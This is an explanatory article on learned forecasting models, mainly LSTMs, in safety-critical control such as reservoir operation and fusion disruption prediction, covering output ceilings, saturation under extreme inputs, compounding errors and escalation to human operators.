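# Learned forecasting models in safety-critical control: unfamiliar inputs, fixed safety limits and handover to people

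## What does a learned forecaster do in a control system?

A learned forecaster is a model fitted to past data to predict future values of a quantity, such as the load on a power grid tomorrow morning, the flow of a river into a reservoir over the next few hours, or a patient's blood glucose half an hour from now. A training program, rather than a person, sets the prediction rule by adjusting the model's parameters until its predictions closely fit a historical record. Engineers then run the model on new measurements. This works well enough that grid operators, dam operators and device makers increasingly let such forecasts influence what their equipment does. However, in conditions unlike the historical record, a forecast can be badly wrong and look no different from an accurate one.

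### The control loop

A control system works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the plant, the engineering term for whatever is being controlled, such as a boiler or a river basin. A model predicts how that state will change, a rule or a person decides on a command, and actuators such as valves, motors and gates carry it out. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle repeats. Many controllers skip the prediction; a simple household thermostat reacts only to the current temperature. Prediction is useful when action takes time, because by the time a measurement shows a problem, it may be too late to act on it.

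In a large installation, the control loop runs through several layers of equipment. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, sort these layers by a standard hierarchy called the Purdue model in their joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. From bottom to top, the layers are sensors and actuators, local controllers, supervisory systems for one process, supervisory systems for the whole site, and the office network. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers and large language models in the office network. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants, so the forecasters that matter here are mostly models specialised for one job.

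A control loop is safety-critical when its failure can hurt people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists power-grid control, water treatment, reactor cooling and shutdown, ventilators and defibrillators among the examples. It treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. Existing standards expect failure rates below one in a billion from critical subsystems, whereas an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and forecasting river flows differs from recognizing images, but the gap of more than seven orders of magnitude is large enough for a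 rough comparison to be useful. The National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close this gap by statistical learning alone, so the rest of the loop has to provide the remaining reduction in risk.

### An invented reservoir

As an example, we use a made-up reservoir with a surface area of 2 km². We treat this area as constant, so every 2 million cubic metres of water added raises the level by one metre. The level must never pass 100 m. The dam normally releases 100 cubic metres per second (m³/s) and can release at most 300 m³/s. Its gates take one hour to open, and we cautiously assume that the release stays at 100 m³/s during that hour. An LSTM, a type of neural network described below, forecasts the inflow every hour. The worst flood the designers plan for brings 500 m³/s for six hours.

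An inflow that exceeds the release by 100 m³/s adds 360,000 m³ in an hour, which raises the level by 18 cm. In the worst-case flood at normal release, the surplus is 400 m³/s and the water rises 72 cm an hour. Opening the gates fully only halves that, to 36 cm an hour. The operator can't stop the rise once the flood has arrived, but can make room for it beforehand. With the gates fully open and an ordinary inflow of 100 m³/s, the level falls by 36 cm for each hour of correct warning. Acting on a false warning wastes water that farms or turbines could have used and triples the flow in the river below the dam, where people may be fishing.

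In *Operational Streamflow Forecasting for Cascaded Reservoirs in the Dadu River Basin*, Zhang (2026) used an LSTM to forecast streamflow up to ten days ahead for a chain of Chinese reservoirs. At two of the sites, it scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard hydrology measure on which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

### Where the forecast enters the loop

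The most cautious arrangement is to show the forecast to a person and leave the decision to them. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the American West, is trying this with the company Upstream Tech. *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts* (Yachnin, 2025) puts the contract at $680,000. *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions* (Read, Frans and colleagues) describes hourly forecasts up to ten days ahead for 20 sites, with uses that include flood control at Folsom Lake in California. Before the storms of December 2025, forecasts issued a week ahead predicted more inflow at one site than its reservoir could store. This anecdote is encouraging, but Upstream Tech staff co-wrote the paper, and the two-year evaluation is still to come.

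A forecast that starts as advice can easily end up setting the command. *Optimal Reservoir Operations using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2021) proposes calculating a dam's daily release by adding the inflow that an LSTM predicts to the amount available from storage. Under such a rule, any error in the forecast changes the commanded release by the same amount. If the forecast for the invented reservoir were 100 m³/s too low, the water level would rise 18 cm an hour until something other than the forecast intervened.

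In model predictive control, the controller uses a model at every time step to test many sequences of future commands. It scores the predicted results and picks the best sequence that respects the limits. It then carries out only the first command and repeats the process at the next step with new measurements. For the reservoir, the controller might compare gate schedules for the next twelve hours, predicting the water level by adding forecast inflow and subtracting planned release. It would reject any schedule predicted to raise the water above 100 m and prefer those that waste the least water.

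Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, used an LSTM as the model of the plant, so that the network predicts how the plant will respond to each command. They proved that the resulting control loop settles at its target and tested it on a simulated reactor that neutralises acidity. The proof makes the large assumption that the trained network represents the plant exactly, and they also propose a way to estimate how far the two differ. Model errors are a greater concern here than when a forecaster only gives advice, because the optimiser searches for commands with good predicted results and may choose one whose prediction is good only because the model is wrong.

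In some machines, the forecast triggers a protective action without any human decision. Tokamaks, a type of fusion experiment, hold hot plasma in a magnetic field. Occasionally the plasma escapes confinement within milliseconds, in what is called a disruption, and this can damage the vessel. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built for one such device in China. Every millisecond, a neural network takes in the last 20 milliseconds of eight signals, including plasma current, density and position, and outputs the probability of a disruption. When the probability passes a preset threshold, the control system orders a massive injection of gas to limit the damage. The whole response takes less than a millisecond.

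Over several hundred discharges, the predictor caught 82.4 percent of the disruptions and had a false-alarm rate of 16.5 percent. In an experiment, a false alarm spoils one discharge, so a rate of about one in six may be acceptable. The same rate would be unacceptable in a system that opens a dam's gates. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right setting depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

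### Networks with a memory

Many of these forecasters are recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and updates an internal memory by combining each new measurement with the memory from the previous step (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026, *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*). This design suits rivers because the same cloudburst produces far more flow from soaked ground than from dry ground. A forecaster therefore needs a running record of how wet the basin is, and the network's memory can serve as that record.

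Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long stretches. They may use the last five steps well but learn nothing useful from fifty steps back. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to fix this. Its internal memory, called the cell state, can carry information across many steps. At each step the network computes a second signal, the hidden state, from the cell state and uses it to produce the forecast. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) describes the LSTM's three gates, which are small calculations inside the network. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on to the hidden state. Training sets the parameters of all three. The hidden state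 stays within fixed bounds, which matters a good deal when a flood exceeds anything in the record.

*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the global river forecaster of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a standard single-layer LSTM. It takes 180 days of five weather variables and roughly 200 fixed attributes of the land that drains into the river, and forecasts ten days of flow. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes another LSTM, which estimates whether a flash flood is likely in a given area within 24 hours.

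Some learned forecasters use architectures other than LSTMs. The fusion predictor above uses a convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the signal. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, take in a whole stretch of history at once and weigh its parts against each other. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) note that operational river forecasting still relies mainly on recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and report a transformer that does at least as well. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe score was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for an LSTM trained on the same data with the same computing budget. Its margin of error overlaps with that of Google's published forecasts, which come from a recurrent model trained on more rivers. Both recurrent networks and transformers are reasonable choices for a new forecaster.

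### Unfamiliar inputs

Each of these models depends on its training distribution, meaning which values occur in the conditions its training data came from, how often, and in what combinations. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a value or combination of values unlike those in that distribution. The National Academies state that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether a given input is covered. Part of the difficulty is the size of the input. The European river model's window holds 900 weather readings (180 days times five variables), and no two half-years of weather are alike, so every input is new in some way and a check has to separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

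The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is a value outside the training range. Suppose the wettest hour on record at the hypothetical reservoir brought 60 mm of rain, and a storm now brings 90 mm in an hour. Software can catch this by comparing each reading with the highest and lowest on record.

The same check cannot catch a new combination of ordinary values. Heavy rain, a deep snowpack and a warm day may each appear in the record dozens of times but never together, and their combination can send down far more water than any of them alone. Even a small change can make a learned controller perform much worse. The National Academies describe a drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human pilots easily beat it after a slight change to the track.

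Sometimes the inputs look familiar but the relation between input and outcome has changed. After a wildfire strips the hills above the reservoir, rain that used to soak in runs straight off. The rainfall figures are not, strictly speaking, out-of-distribution (OOD), so the change can be detected only by comparing forecasts with what the river then did. A version of this problem arises when fusion researchers move a disruption predictor to another machine. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) reports that performance then degrades severely.

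River forecasting models have a less obvious mismatch between their training and operating inputs. They usually learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, but run on weather forecasts, which have their own errors. A forecast of 20 mm of rain therefore does not imply quite the same river flow as a reconstructed 20 mm. Taccari and colleagues trained their model on 40 years of reanalysis and then adjusted it on four years of real forecasts, which worked better than training on the forecasts alone. They consider the mismatch largely independent of architecture, so switching from an LSTM to a transformer would not remove it.

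Finally, the input may be wrong. A blocked rain gauge reports zero in a downpour, which looks like an ordinary dry-weather reading. Missing data are less serious because the software at least detects the gap. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) reports that withholding weather forecasts from a river model lowered its median score for catching flood peaks, where 1 is perfect, from 0.74 to 0.62 on American rivers and from 0.55 to 0.46 on Indian ones. That decline is modest, but the test doesn't show how the model would handle an input that is plausible and false.

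These cases overlap, and they can call for opposite responses. A reading of 90 mm may mean there is a record storm and the dam should open its gates at once, or it may mean the gauge is broken and the dam should not. Engineers can put three safeguards between such an input and the gates. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that scores each input while the system runs and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. A safety envelope is the set of system states and commands that fixed, hand-written rules allow, whatever the learned model forecasts. Escalation passes the decision from the automation to a human operator.

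## What does an LSTM predict when its input exceeds anything in training?

When rain far exceeds anything in the training record, an LSTM usually predicts a flow similar in size to the large flows in that record, and still more rain barely changes the prediction. One reason is that the network's last step adds up numbers confined to a fixed range, so no input can push the forecast past a certain maximum. In experiments, forecasts level off well below that maximum, apparently because the gates stop new information from entering the memory.

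### The equations

At each time step $t$, the network receives a list of measurements $x_t$, such as the past hour's rain and temperature. It also keeps two lists of numbers from the step before, the cell state $c_{t-1}$ and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. Each list has one entry per hidden unit, and river models often have between 64 and 256 units. Six equations produce the new lists, here in the notation of Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*:

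$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates, and $g_t$ is the cell input, the new information that this step could add to the memory. Each $W$ is a table of weights that multiplies the measurements, each $U$ is a table of weights that multiplies the previous hidden state, and each $b$ is a list of constants. Training sets these weights and constants, which then stay fixed. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists.

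The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a gate sets what fraction of a value passes through. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. In the fifth equation, a cell with a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.5 keeps 90 percent of its old value and adds half of the cell input.

A final layer, the readout, turns the hidden state into a forecast $\hat{y}_t$:

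$$\hat{y}_t = \beta + w_1 h_{t,1} + w_2 h_{t,2} + \dots + w_n h_{t,n}$$

Here $w_k$ is the readout weight of unit $k$, $h_{t,k}$ is that unit's hidden state, $n$ is the number of units and $\beta$ is the constant bias.

Both squeezing functions flatten at their ends, which engineers call saturation. Raising the input of tanh from 0 to 1 raises its output from 0 to 0.76, but raising the input from 2 to 3 raises the output only from 0.96 to 0.995. Saturation stops the numbers inside the network from growing without limit and ruining the training. When Baste and colleagues replaced the tanh in the sixth equation with a function that doesn't saturate, training became unstable and they abandoned the change.

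### The output ceiling

The output gate lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh beside it lies between −1 and 1, so every hidden unit lies between −1 and 1. A unit can therefore add at most the absolute value of its readout weight to the forecast, and

$$\hat{y}_t < \beta + |w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|.$$

No measurement appears on the right-hand side. Once training ends, the ceiling is fixed, whatever the weather does.

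Suppose the forecaster at the invented reservoir has four hidden units with readout weights of 150, 100, 60 and 20 m³/s and a bias of 20 m³/s. Its forecast cannot exceed 20 + 150 + 100 + 60 + 20 = 350 m³/s. The worst-case flood brings 500 m³/s, so the forecast will be at least 150 m³/s too low. With the gates fully open, a controller using a forecast of 350 m³/s would calculate that the water will rise 9 cm an hour, or 54 cm over the six-hour flood. The water would actually rise 36 cm an hour, or 2.16 m. If the controller had left only 54 cm below the 100 m limit, the water would exceed the limit by 1.62 m.

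That is the most favourable case, because the forecast approaches 350 m³/s only when all four units approach 1 together. If they reach 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 instead, the forecast is 287 m³/s. The dam can release more than this, so the controller would calculate that fully open gates will lower the water during a flood that is raising it by 36 cm an hour.

The ceiling's height depends on the training data, because training enlarges the readout weights if that is necessary to reproduce large flows. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, compared one LSTM trained on data from 531 American river basins with 531 LSTMs, each trained on one of those basins. Over a test period of about ten years, only 10 observed daily flows exceeded the shared model's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin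 models. A network whose training data include a very wet basin has weights large enough to predict a record flood in a drier one.

This is a strong argument for training on many rivers, but in 122 of the 150 papers that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, models were trained on individual basins. A dam operator who fits an LSTM only to the dam's own river is likely to get a model whose highest possible forecast is low.

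### Design storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested what happens as an LSTM nears its ceiling. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river). The networks estimated each day's flow from the past year of rain, temperature, sunshine and snow, and from 22 fixed attributes of the catchment. They did very well on five later years of ordinary data, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe score of 0.84.

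The researchers then picked 25 catchments with a weather station in or near them and found 201 days of very heavy rain in the test years. They replaced the rain on those days with design storms, statistical estimates of rare rainfall that engineers use to size dams and drains. The storms were of sizes that occur on average once in 50, 100 or 300 years, and they lasted one, three or five days.

Hydrologists often express flow in millimetres per day, the depth of water if a day's flow were spread evenly over the catchment, so that they can compare it directly with rain. The average ceiling of the five networks was 73 mm a day, but the largest flow in their training data was 183 mm a day. On average, the networks would therefore have underestimated that flood by at least 60 percent, even though they had been trained on it.

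In practice, the predicted flows stayed below the ceiling. The highest flow predicted for any design storm was 60 mm a day, from 304 mm of rain in one day. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 mm a day for three days and for five days, far more than is physically realistic, and the predicted flow still did not pass 60 mm a day. They call this lower maximum the design limit.

As the storms grew, the predictions rose ever more slowly. In the three catchments with the strongest response, rain increased by 39 percent from the 50-year to the 300-year storm and the predicted flow by 6 percent. For the most responsive event in each of the 25 catchments, rain increased by 43 percent and the predicted flow by 25 percent. Hydrologists would expect flow to rise ever faster, because more of the ground becomes waterlogged as a storm goes on and a larger share of each additional millimetre runs off into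 the river, but in the LSTMs' predictions that share shrank. The flattening was much weaker in catchments where little rain runs off, because the predictions there stayed far below the limit.

### Gates that shut before the memory is full

Baste and colleagues tested whether the flattening occurs because the cell state grows so large that its tanh saturates. They counted how many of the 64 units had a tanh output with an absolute value of at least 0.9. During one-day design storms in three catchments, about 41 to 75 percent of the units did, and this share hardly changed as the rain increased. Even 1,000 mm in a day did not saturate all the units. Three-day storms saturated considerably more of them.

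The equations help explain why duration matters. The input gate is below 1 and the cell input is between −1 and 1, so one step adds less than 1 to any cell, however hard it rains. For tanh to reach 0.9, the cell has to reach about 1.47, so a cell that starts at zero needs at least two days of input.

Baste and colleagues found that, for most of the one-day storms, the rain never entered the cell state. The input gate filtered it out, or the forget gate discarded most of the stored history. Losing the history is also harmful because it includes how wet the ground was before the storm.

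A gate can do this because its value also depends on the rain. Suppose that, in one unit of the reservoir's forecaster, the input gate is $\sigma(9.5 - 0.11r)$ and the cell input is $\tanh(0.02r)$, where $r$ is the past hour's rain in millimetres. These formulas are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the other measurements and the previous hidden state.

| Rain in the hour (mm) | Input gate | Cell input | Amount added to the memory |
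|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 60 (highest on record) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.001 |

Up to 60 mm in an hour, the highest rainfall in the training data, more rain adds more to the memory, as it should. Just above that, the gate begins to close faster than the cell input grows, so an hour with 90 mm adds only as much to the memory as an hour with 20 mm, even though the cell is far from saturated. Training did not correct this because the data include no higher rainfall, and the formula works well up to 60 mm.

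One weakness of the Swiss experiment, which the team acknowledges, is that it changed only the rain. In a real 300-year storm, temperature and sunshine would differ too, so each altered day was an unfamiliar combination of weather as well as an unfamiliar amount of rain, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The team reduced this problem by altering only days that were already very wet. Another weakness is that the team used rainfall at single stations, although the networks had learned from catchment averages.

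This caveat applies to the shape of the response and to what the gates did. It does not affect the 73 mm ceiling, which follows from the readout weights alone, and the 183 mm flood was a real event.

### Larger networks and hybrid models

Adding hidden units and training data raises the limits, but not by enough. Baste and colleagues trained larger networks, including one on Swiss and American catchments together, and ran the same design storms through them. Flows in the table are in mm a day.

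| Model | Ceiling | Highest flow reached | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LSTMs, 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| One LSTM, 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| One LSTM, 256 units, Swiss and American data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid model, Swiss data | none | 144 | 183 |

The largest network has a ceiling more than twice as high as the original's, but the flow it reached is little more than a third of the largest in its training data. A training objective that puts extra weight on the largest error raised the ceiling to about 101 mm without a matching rise in the flows that the networks reached, and the median score on ordinary data fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The sLSTM, a newer variant, had a lower ceiling of about 66 mm. It uses an exponential function in its input and forget gates, which seems like a natural remedy for gates that saturate, but it needs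 extra steps to keep the exponentials under control.

It is unclear why training leaves the ceiling so low. Only 66 days in the Swiss training data had flows above 73 mm, about 0.01 percent of the total, so getting them wrong adds little to a network's training error. Baste and colleagues also mention noisy measurements, and that extreme floods may form differently from ordinary ones, with water running over the surface instead of through the soil. They could not tell which explanation matters most.

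The hybrid model in the last row combines an LSTM with HBV, a conventional Swedish model that tracks water through a catchment using a few simple stores, such as snow and soil. Every day the LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, which then calculate the flow. Water that enters HBV's stores has to leave them by some route. In the three most responsive catchments, the hybrid's predicted flow rose by 51 percent when the rain rose by 39 percent. The LSTM inside it saturated much as the stand-alone ones did, but this did less harm because, even with fixed parameters, HBV sends more water downstream when more rain falls.

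A nearly proportional response is safer than a flat one, but it can still be wrong. If the share of rain that runs off grows during an extreme storm, a proportional model will also underestimate the flow. Baste and colleagues do not claim that the hybrid's predictions match how the rivers would respond.

### Tests on real floods

Earlier tests had been more reassuring. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flooding from Hurricane Harvey when its designers chose the rain gauges carefully. The most thorough early test is in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), by Frame, Kratzert and colleagues. For each of several hundred American basins, they sorted the years of record by peak flow. They trained the LSTM only on years in which the peak was no larger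 than a five-year flood, which has a 20 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, and tested it on years with larger peaks.

The LSTM scored 0.81 on the Nash–Sutcliffe measure in those years. The Sacramento model, a conventional model with simple water stores, scored 0.66, and the US National Water Model, which simulates the physics in more detail, scored 0.67. The LSTM underestimated the highest 2 percent of flows by 17 percent, compared with 31 percent for the Sacramento model and 20 percent for the National Water Model. Frame and colleagues also tried an LSTM whose structure forces it to conserve water, which did worse on the extremes than the plain LSTM.

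These results are compatible with the Swiss ones because the tests used different definitions of extreme. Frame and colleagues held back floods that were unusual for their basin. Their LSTM was trained on hundreds of basins together, and a flood that is unprecedented in a dry basin can be an ordinary size for a wet one, well below the prediction ceiling that all the basins share. Many of the test floods were also only somewhat rarer than the five-year level, whereas the Swiss design storms started at the 50-year level. And most days in a flood year are not flood days, so a good score over the whole year is weak evidence that the model predicted the peak well.

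On the other hand, Frame and colleagues used real storms, with all the inputs in their natural combinations, and compared the predictions with what the rivers did. Nobody knows what the Swiss rivers would have done in the design storms. The American test is the better guide to how a network trained on many basins predicts moderately rare floods.

The LSTM's advantage disappears on the most extreme events. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the American test with a hybrid model. According to Baste and colleagues, the hybrid was slightly better than the LSTM on these events, and the LSTM's predictions lacked the few very high values in the real flows.

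Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, found a larger gap in hourly predictions. For floods above the 100-year level, an LSTM missed the height of the peak by a median of 59.4 percent. A hybrid model cut that error to roughly 39 percent and predicted the timing of the peak more accurately. Yet the two models' overall scores were almost the same, 0.726 for the LSTM and 0.710 for the hybrid. The models used different rainfall data, which may explain some of the hybrid's advantage.

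The failure also appears in a published LSTM from flood-forecasting research, in the same family as Google's global flood model. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this LSTM by scaling up the largest storm in an artificial weather record by as much as ten times. The LSTM predicted that only 35 mm of 526 mm of added rain would run off. The soil in the simulated catchment could hold at most 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed the other 491 mm. A simple reference model that conserves water sent between 56 and 100 percent of the added rain downstream.

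The network showed the same flattening as the Swiss networks, although it was trained on far more varied data. The catchment was invented and some inputs were stand-ins, so the result does not measure how the operational system would perform.

Li and colleagues also found that physical structure solves only some of the problems. Their hybrid model passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others. For example, its predicted total runoff changed by 35 percent of the rainfall when precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, although the amount of water was nearly the same.

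### Do newer forecasters escape?

The flattening also occurs in feedforward networks, which pass an input through a series of layers and have no memory. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that if such a network has a single input and uses tanh or sigmoid functions, its output approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. As the input grows, each unit in the first layer saturates, and the gap between its output and its limiting value shrinks exponentially. Every later layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so its outputs are nearly constant too. The gates and cell input of an LSTM saturate in the same way within a single step.

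The theorem describes where the output ends up but not how soon it gets there. A network with small weights might still give sensible outputs well beyond its training range. Dakhmouche and Gorji also tried combining subnetworks of different depths as a remedy. On electricity data, this reduced the squared error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest stretch beyond the training range, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest.

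Transformers mostly use other functions between their layers, so this proof does not cover them. The newest forecasting transformers are time-series foundation models, which learn from huge collections of series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested seven foundation models and two large language models on 37,665 tasks built from simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gave the model a history of how a target responded to changes in certain inputs. The model then had to predict the response to one more change, which either repeated input values from the history or went beyond them.

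The researchers scored each model by how much it reduced the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A score of 100 percent would be perfect, and a negative score is worse than the naive forecast. These are the scores for five of the models:

| Model | Type | Repeated values | Values beyond the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large language model | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large language model | 84.3% | 42.6% |
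| TS-ICL | Time-series foundation model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | Straight-line fit | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Newer forecasters extrapolate better than simple ones but still lose much of their accuracy. The losses grew when several inputs went beyond their past values at once. Both language models scored about 75 percent with one such input, but 19 and 15 percent with five. A major storm would be closer to the case with five. A longer history raised Claude's score on new values from 24 to 58 percent. Claude took more than four minutes per forecast, which is fast enough for hourly reservoir forecasts but too slow for a fusion experiment that must react within a millisecond.

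The linear regression's forecast has no limit and keeps rising or falling for as long as the inputs do, yet it still did worse than repeating the last value. Removing the limit on a network's output would therefore not be enough. Many rules can fit the same past data and agree within its range but disagree outside it, so choosing the right one takes information beyond the data. A hybrid model gets some of that information from physics.

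Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Foundations without Fundamentals* that three foundation models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, leaned towards the historical average and underestimated exponential growth, even when the series had no noise. Further training of Chronos-2 on exponential series cut several kinds of error by more than half, so the model's design does not prevent it from learning such growth. But training it on all 28 of the team's basic patterns together improved it only slightly.

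Chronos-2 and a linear model with only 840 parameters were also tested on forecasts for the Delaware River, where water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges. Adding the upstream readings reduced Chronos-2's error by 5.9 percent and the linear model's by 24.2 percent, which left the two about equally accurate. Chronos-2 made little use of the upstream readings, which were the best available warning of what was coming down the river.

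### Why nothing looks wrong

An LSTM applies the same six equations to a record storm as to a drizzle, and always outputs a number. Because that number is a sum of bounded terms, it tends to fall within the range of the river's past flows. A forecast of 287 m³/s at the invented reservoir could be a correct prediction of an ordinary large flood, or it could be the network's output for a flood of 500 m³/s that it cannot represent. The failure would be much easier to catch if the model predicted 9,000 m³/s or a negative flow.

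Near its saturation limit, an LSTM produces almost the same forecast for very different storms, so checking the forecast alone can't show which storm caused it. Small changes in rainfall also barely change the forecast, and an operator could easily mistake this steadiness for reliability.

Standard test scores don't reveal the problem either. Before they altered any rain, Baste and colleagues compared the LSTMs with the hybrid on the 201 days of real heavy rain. The LSTMs had a slightly smaller error, 1.08 mm a day against 1.22, and also did better over the full test period, so anyone choosing by those figures would have picked the LSTM. Li and colleagues give an even plainer example, a deliberately faulty model that loses 15 percent of its water and still scores 0.93 on the Nash–Sutcliffe measure.

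An engineer can easily calculate the forecast ceiling by adding up the readout weights before the network is connected to a dam. At the invented reservoir, the sum gives a maximum forecast of 350 m³/s, so the network cannot predict a flood of 500 m³/s. The lower ceiling that the network's gates impose takes more work to find, because someone has to run design storms through the trained network and see where its forecasts stop rising.

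## What happens when forecasts are fed back or the memory is disturbed?

An error at one time step can spoil an LSTM's later forecasts. If the network uses each prediction as an input to the next, a small error can grow from step to step. Because the cell state carries information forward, one false reading can also distort forecasts for hours or days after the sensor recovers. Engineers can train a network so that such disturbances are certain to fade, but its flow forecasts can still be wrong.

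### Predictions as inputs

Suppose the forecaster at the invented reservoir predicts inflow one hour ahead from the past hour's rain and inflow. To plan gate schedules for the next twelve hours, the controller needs twelve predictions but has a measured inflow only for the first. The usual solution is to use the first prediction in place of the missing measurement, run the network again to get the second, and so on. Engineers call this autoregressive or closed-loop forecasting.

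Let $e_k$ be the error in the prediction for hour $k$. If every step adds a new error $\delta$ and passes on the previous error multiplied by a factor $a$, then

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + \delta = \delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}).$$

Suppose each step makes the prediction 5 m³/s too low. The last column of the table shows how far the water would end up above the level the controller calculated for hour 12.

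| Factor $a$ | Error in hour 1 (m³/s) | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Error in water level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 18 | 23 | 37 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 70 cm |
| 1.2 | 5 | 50 | 198 | 1.60 m |

The error levels off when $a$ is below 1, here at 25 m³/s, but when $a$ is above 1 it grows faster and faster until something limits it, such as the ceiling on an LSTM's output. A test of one-hour forecasts would show the same 5 m³/s error in all three cases.

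In a real network neither $a$ nor $\delta$ stays constant. During training, the network usually receives the previous hour's measured inflow from the record, so it learns only from flows that occurred. When its own predictions are fed back, they can describe a pattern that has never occurred in the river, such as a falling flow after three hours of heavy rain. Each number is ordinary but the combination is out-of-distribution, so the next error is likely to be larger and to make the following input even more unusual.

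Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-Linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction*, mention this accumulation of errors as a weakness of learned physics simulators that advance many values together at each step. Their LSTM avoids it by receiving a known input at every step. It predicts the average stress in a metal plate from the strain (stretching and shearing) applied to the plate. Past strain matters because the metal deforms permanently. They trained the network on loading paths with four segments and 101 steps, then tested it on a path with eight segments and 201 steps. The cumulative error was about 3.0 percent, and the predictions were about as accurate in the second half of the path as in the first.

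This is encouraging evidence that an LSTM's memory need not drift over a long run, although it comes from a single path. The path's length was also less unusual than it sounds, because the team had resampled the training paths to between 25 and 1,001 steps, but the four extra segments of loading were new. The test did not measure closed-loop error growth, because the network never received its own predictions as input.

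Some forecasting models are designed to avoid this feedback. The European river model described earlier takes in weather but not past flow, and other networks predict all the hours at once. An error in the forecast of Tuesday's flow therefore does not become an input to Wednesday's. These models still depend on weather forecasts, which become less accurate further ahead.

### Controllers that change the data

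A controller that acts on a forecast changes what the sensors measure next. Suppose a model that predicts a reservoir's water level was trained on twenty years of records in which operators opened the gates only after the water had started to rise. A new controller acts on the model's forecast and opens the gates fully a day early, while the inflow is still ordinary. That combination is rare in the records, so acting on the forecast has taken the reservoir largely outside the model's training data.

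Retraining a model on the results of its own forecasts can make it less reliable. Suppose the model forecasts a water level of 101 m after heavy rain, so the gates open early and the water peaks at 98 m. The new record pairs heavy rain with a harmless peak. If the engineers retrain the model on that record without the gate commands, it will learn to associate such rain with a harmless peak and may not forecast the danger next time.

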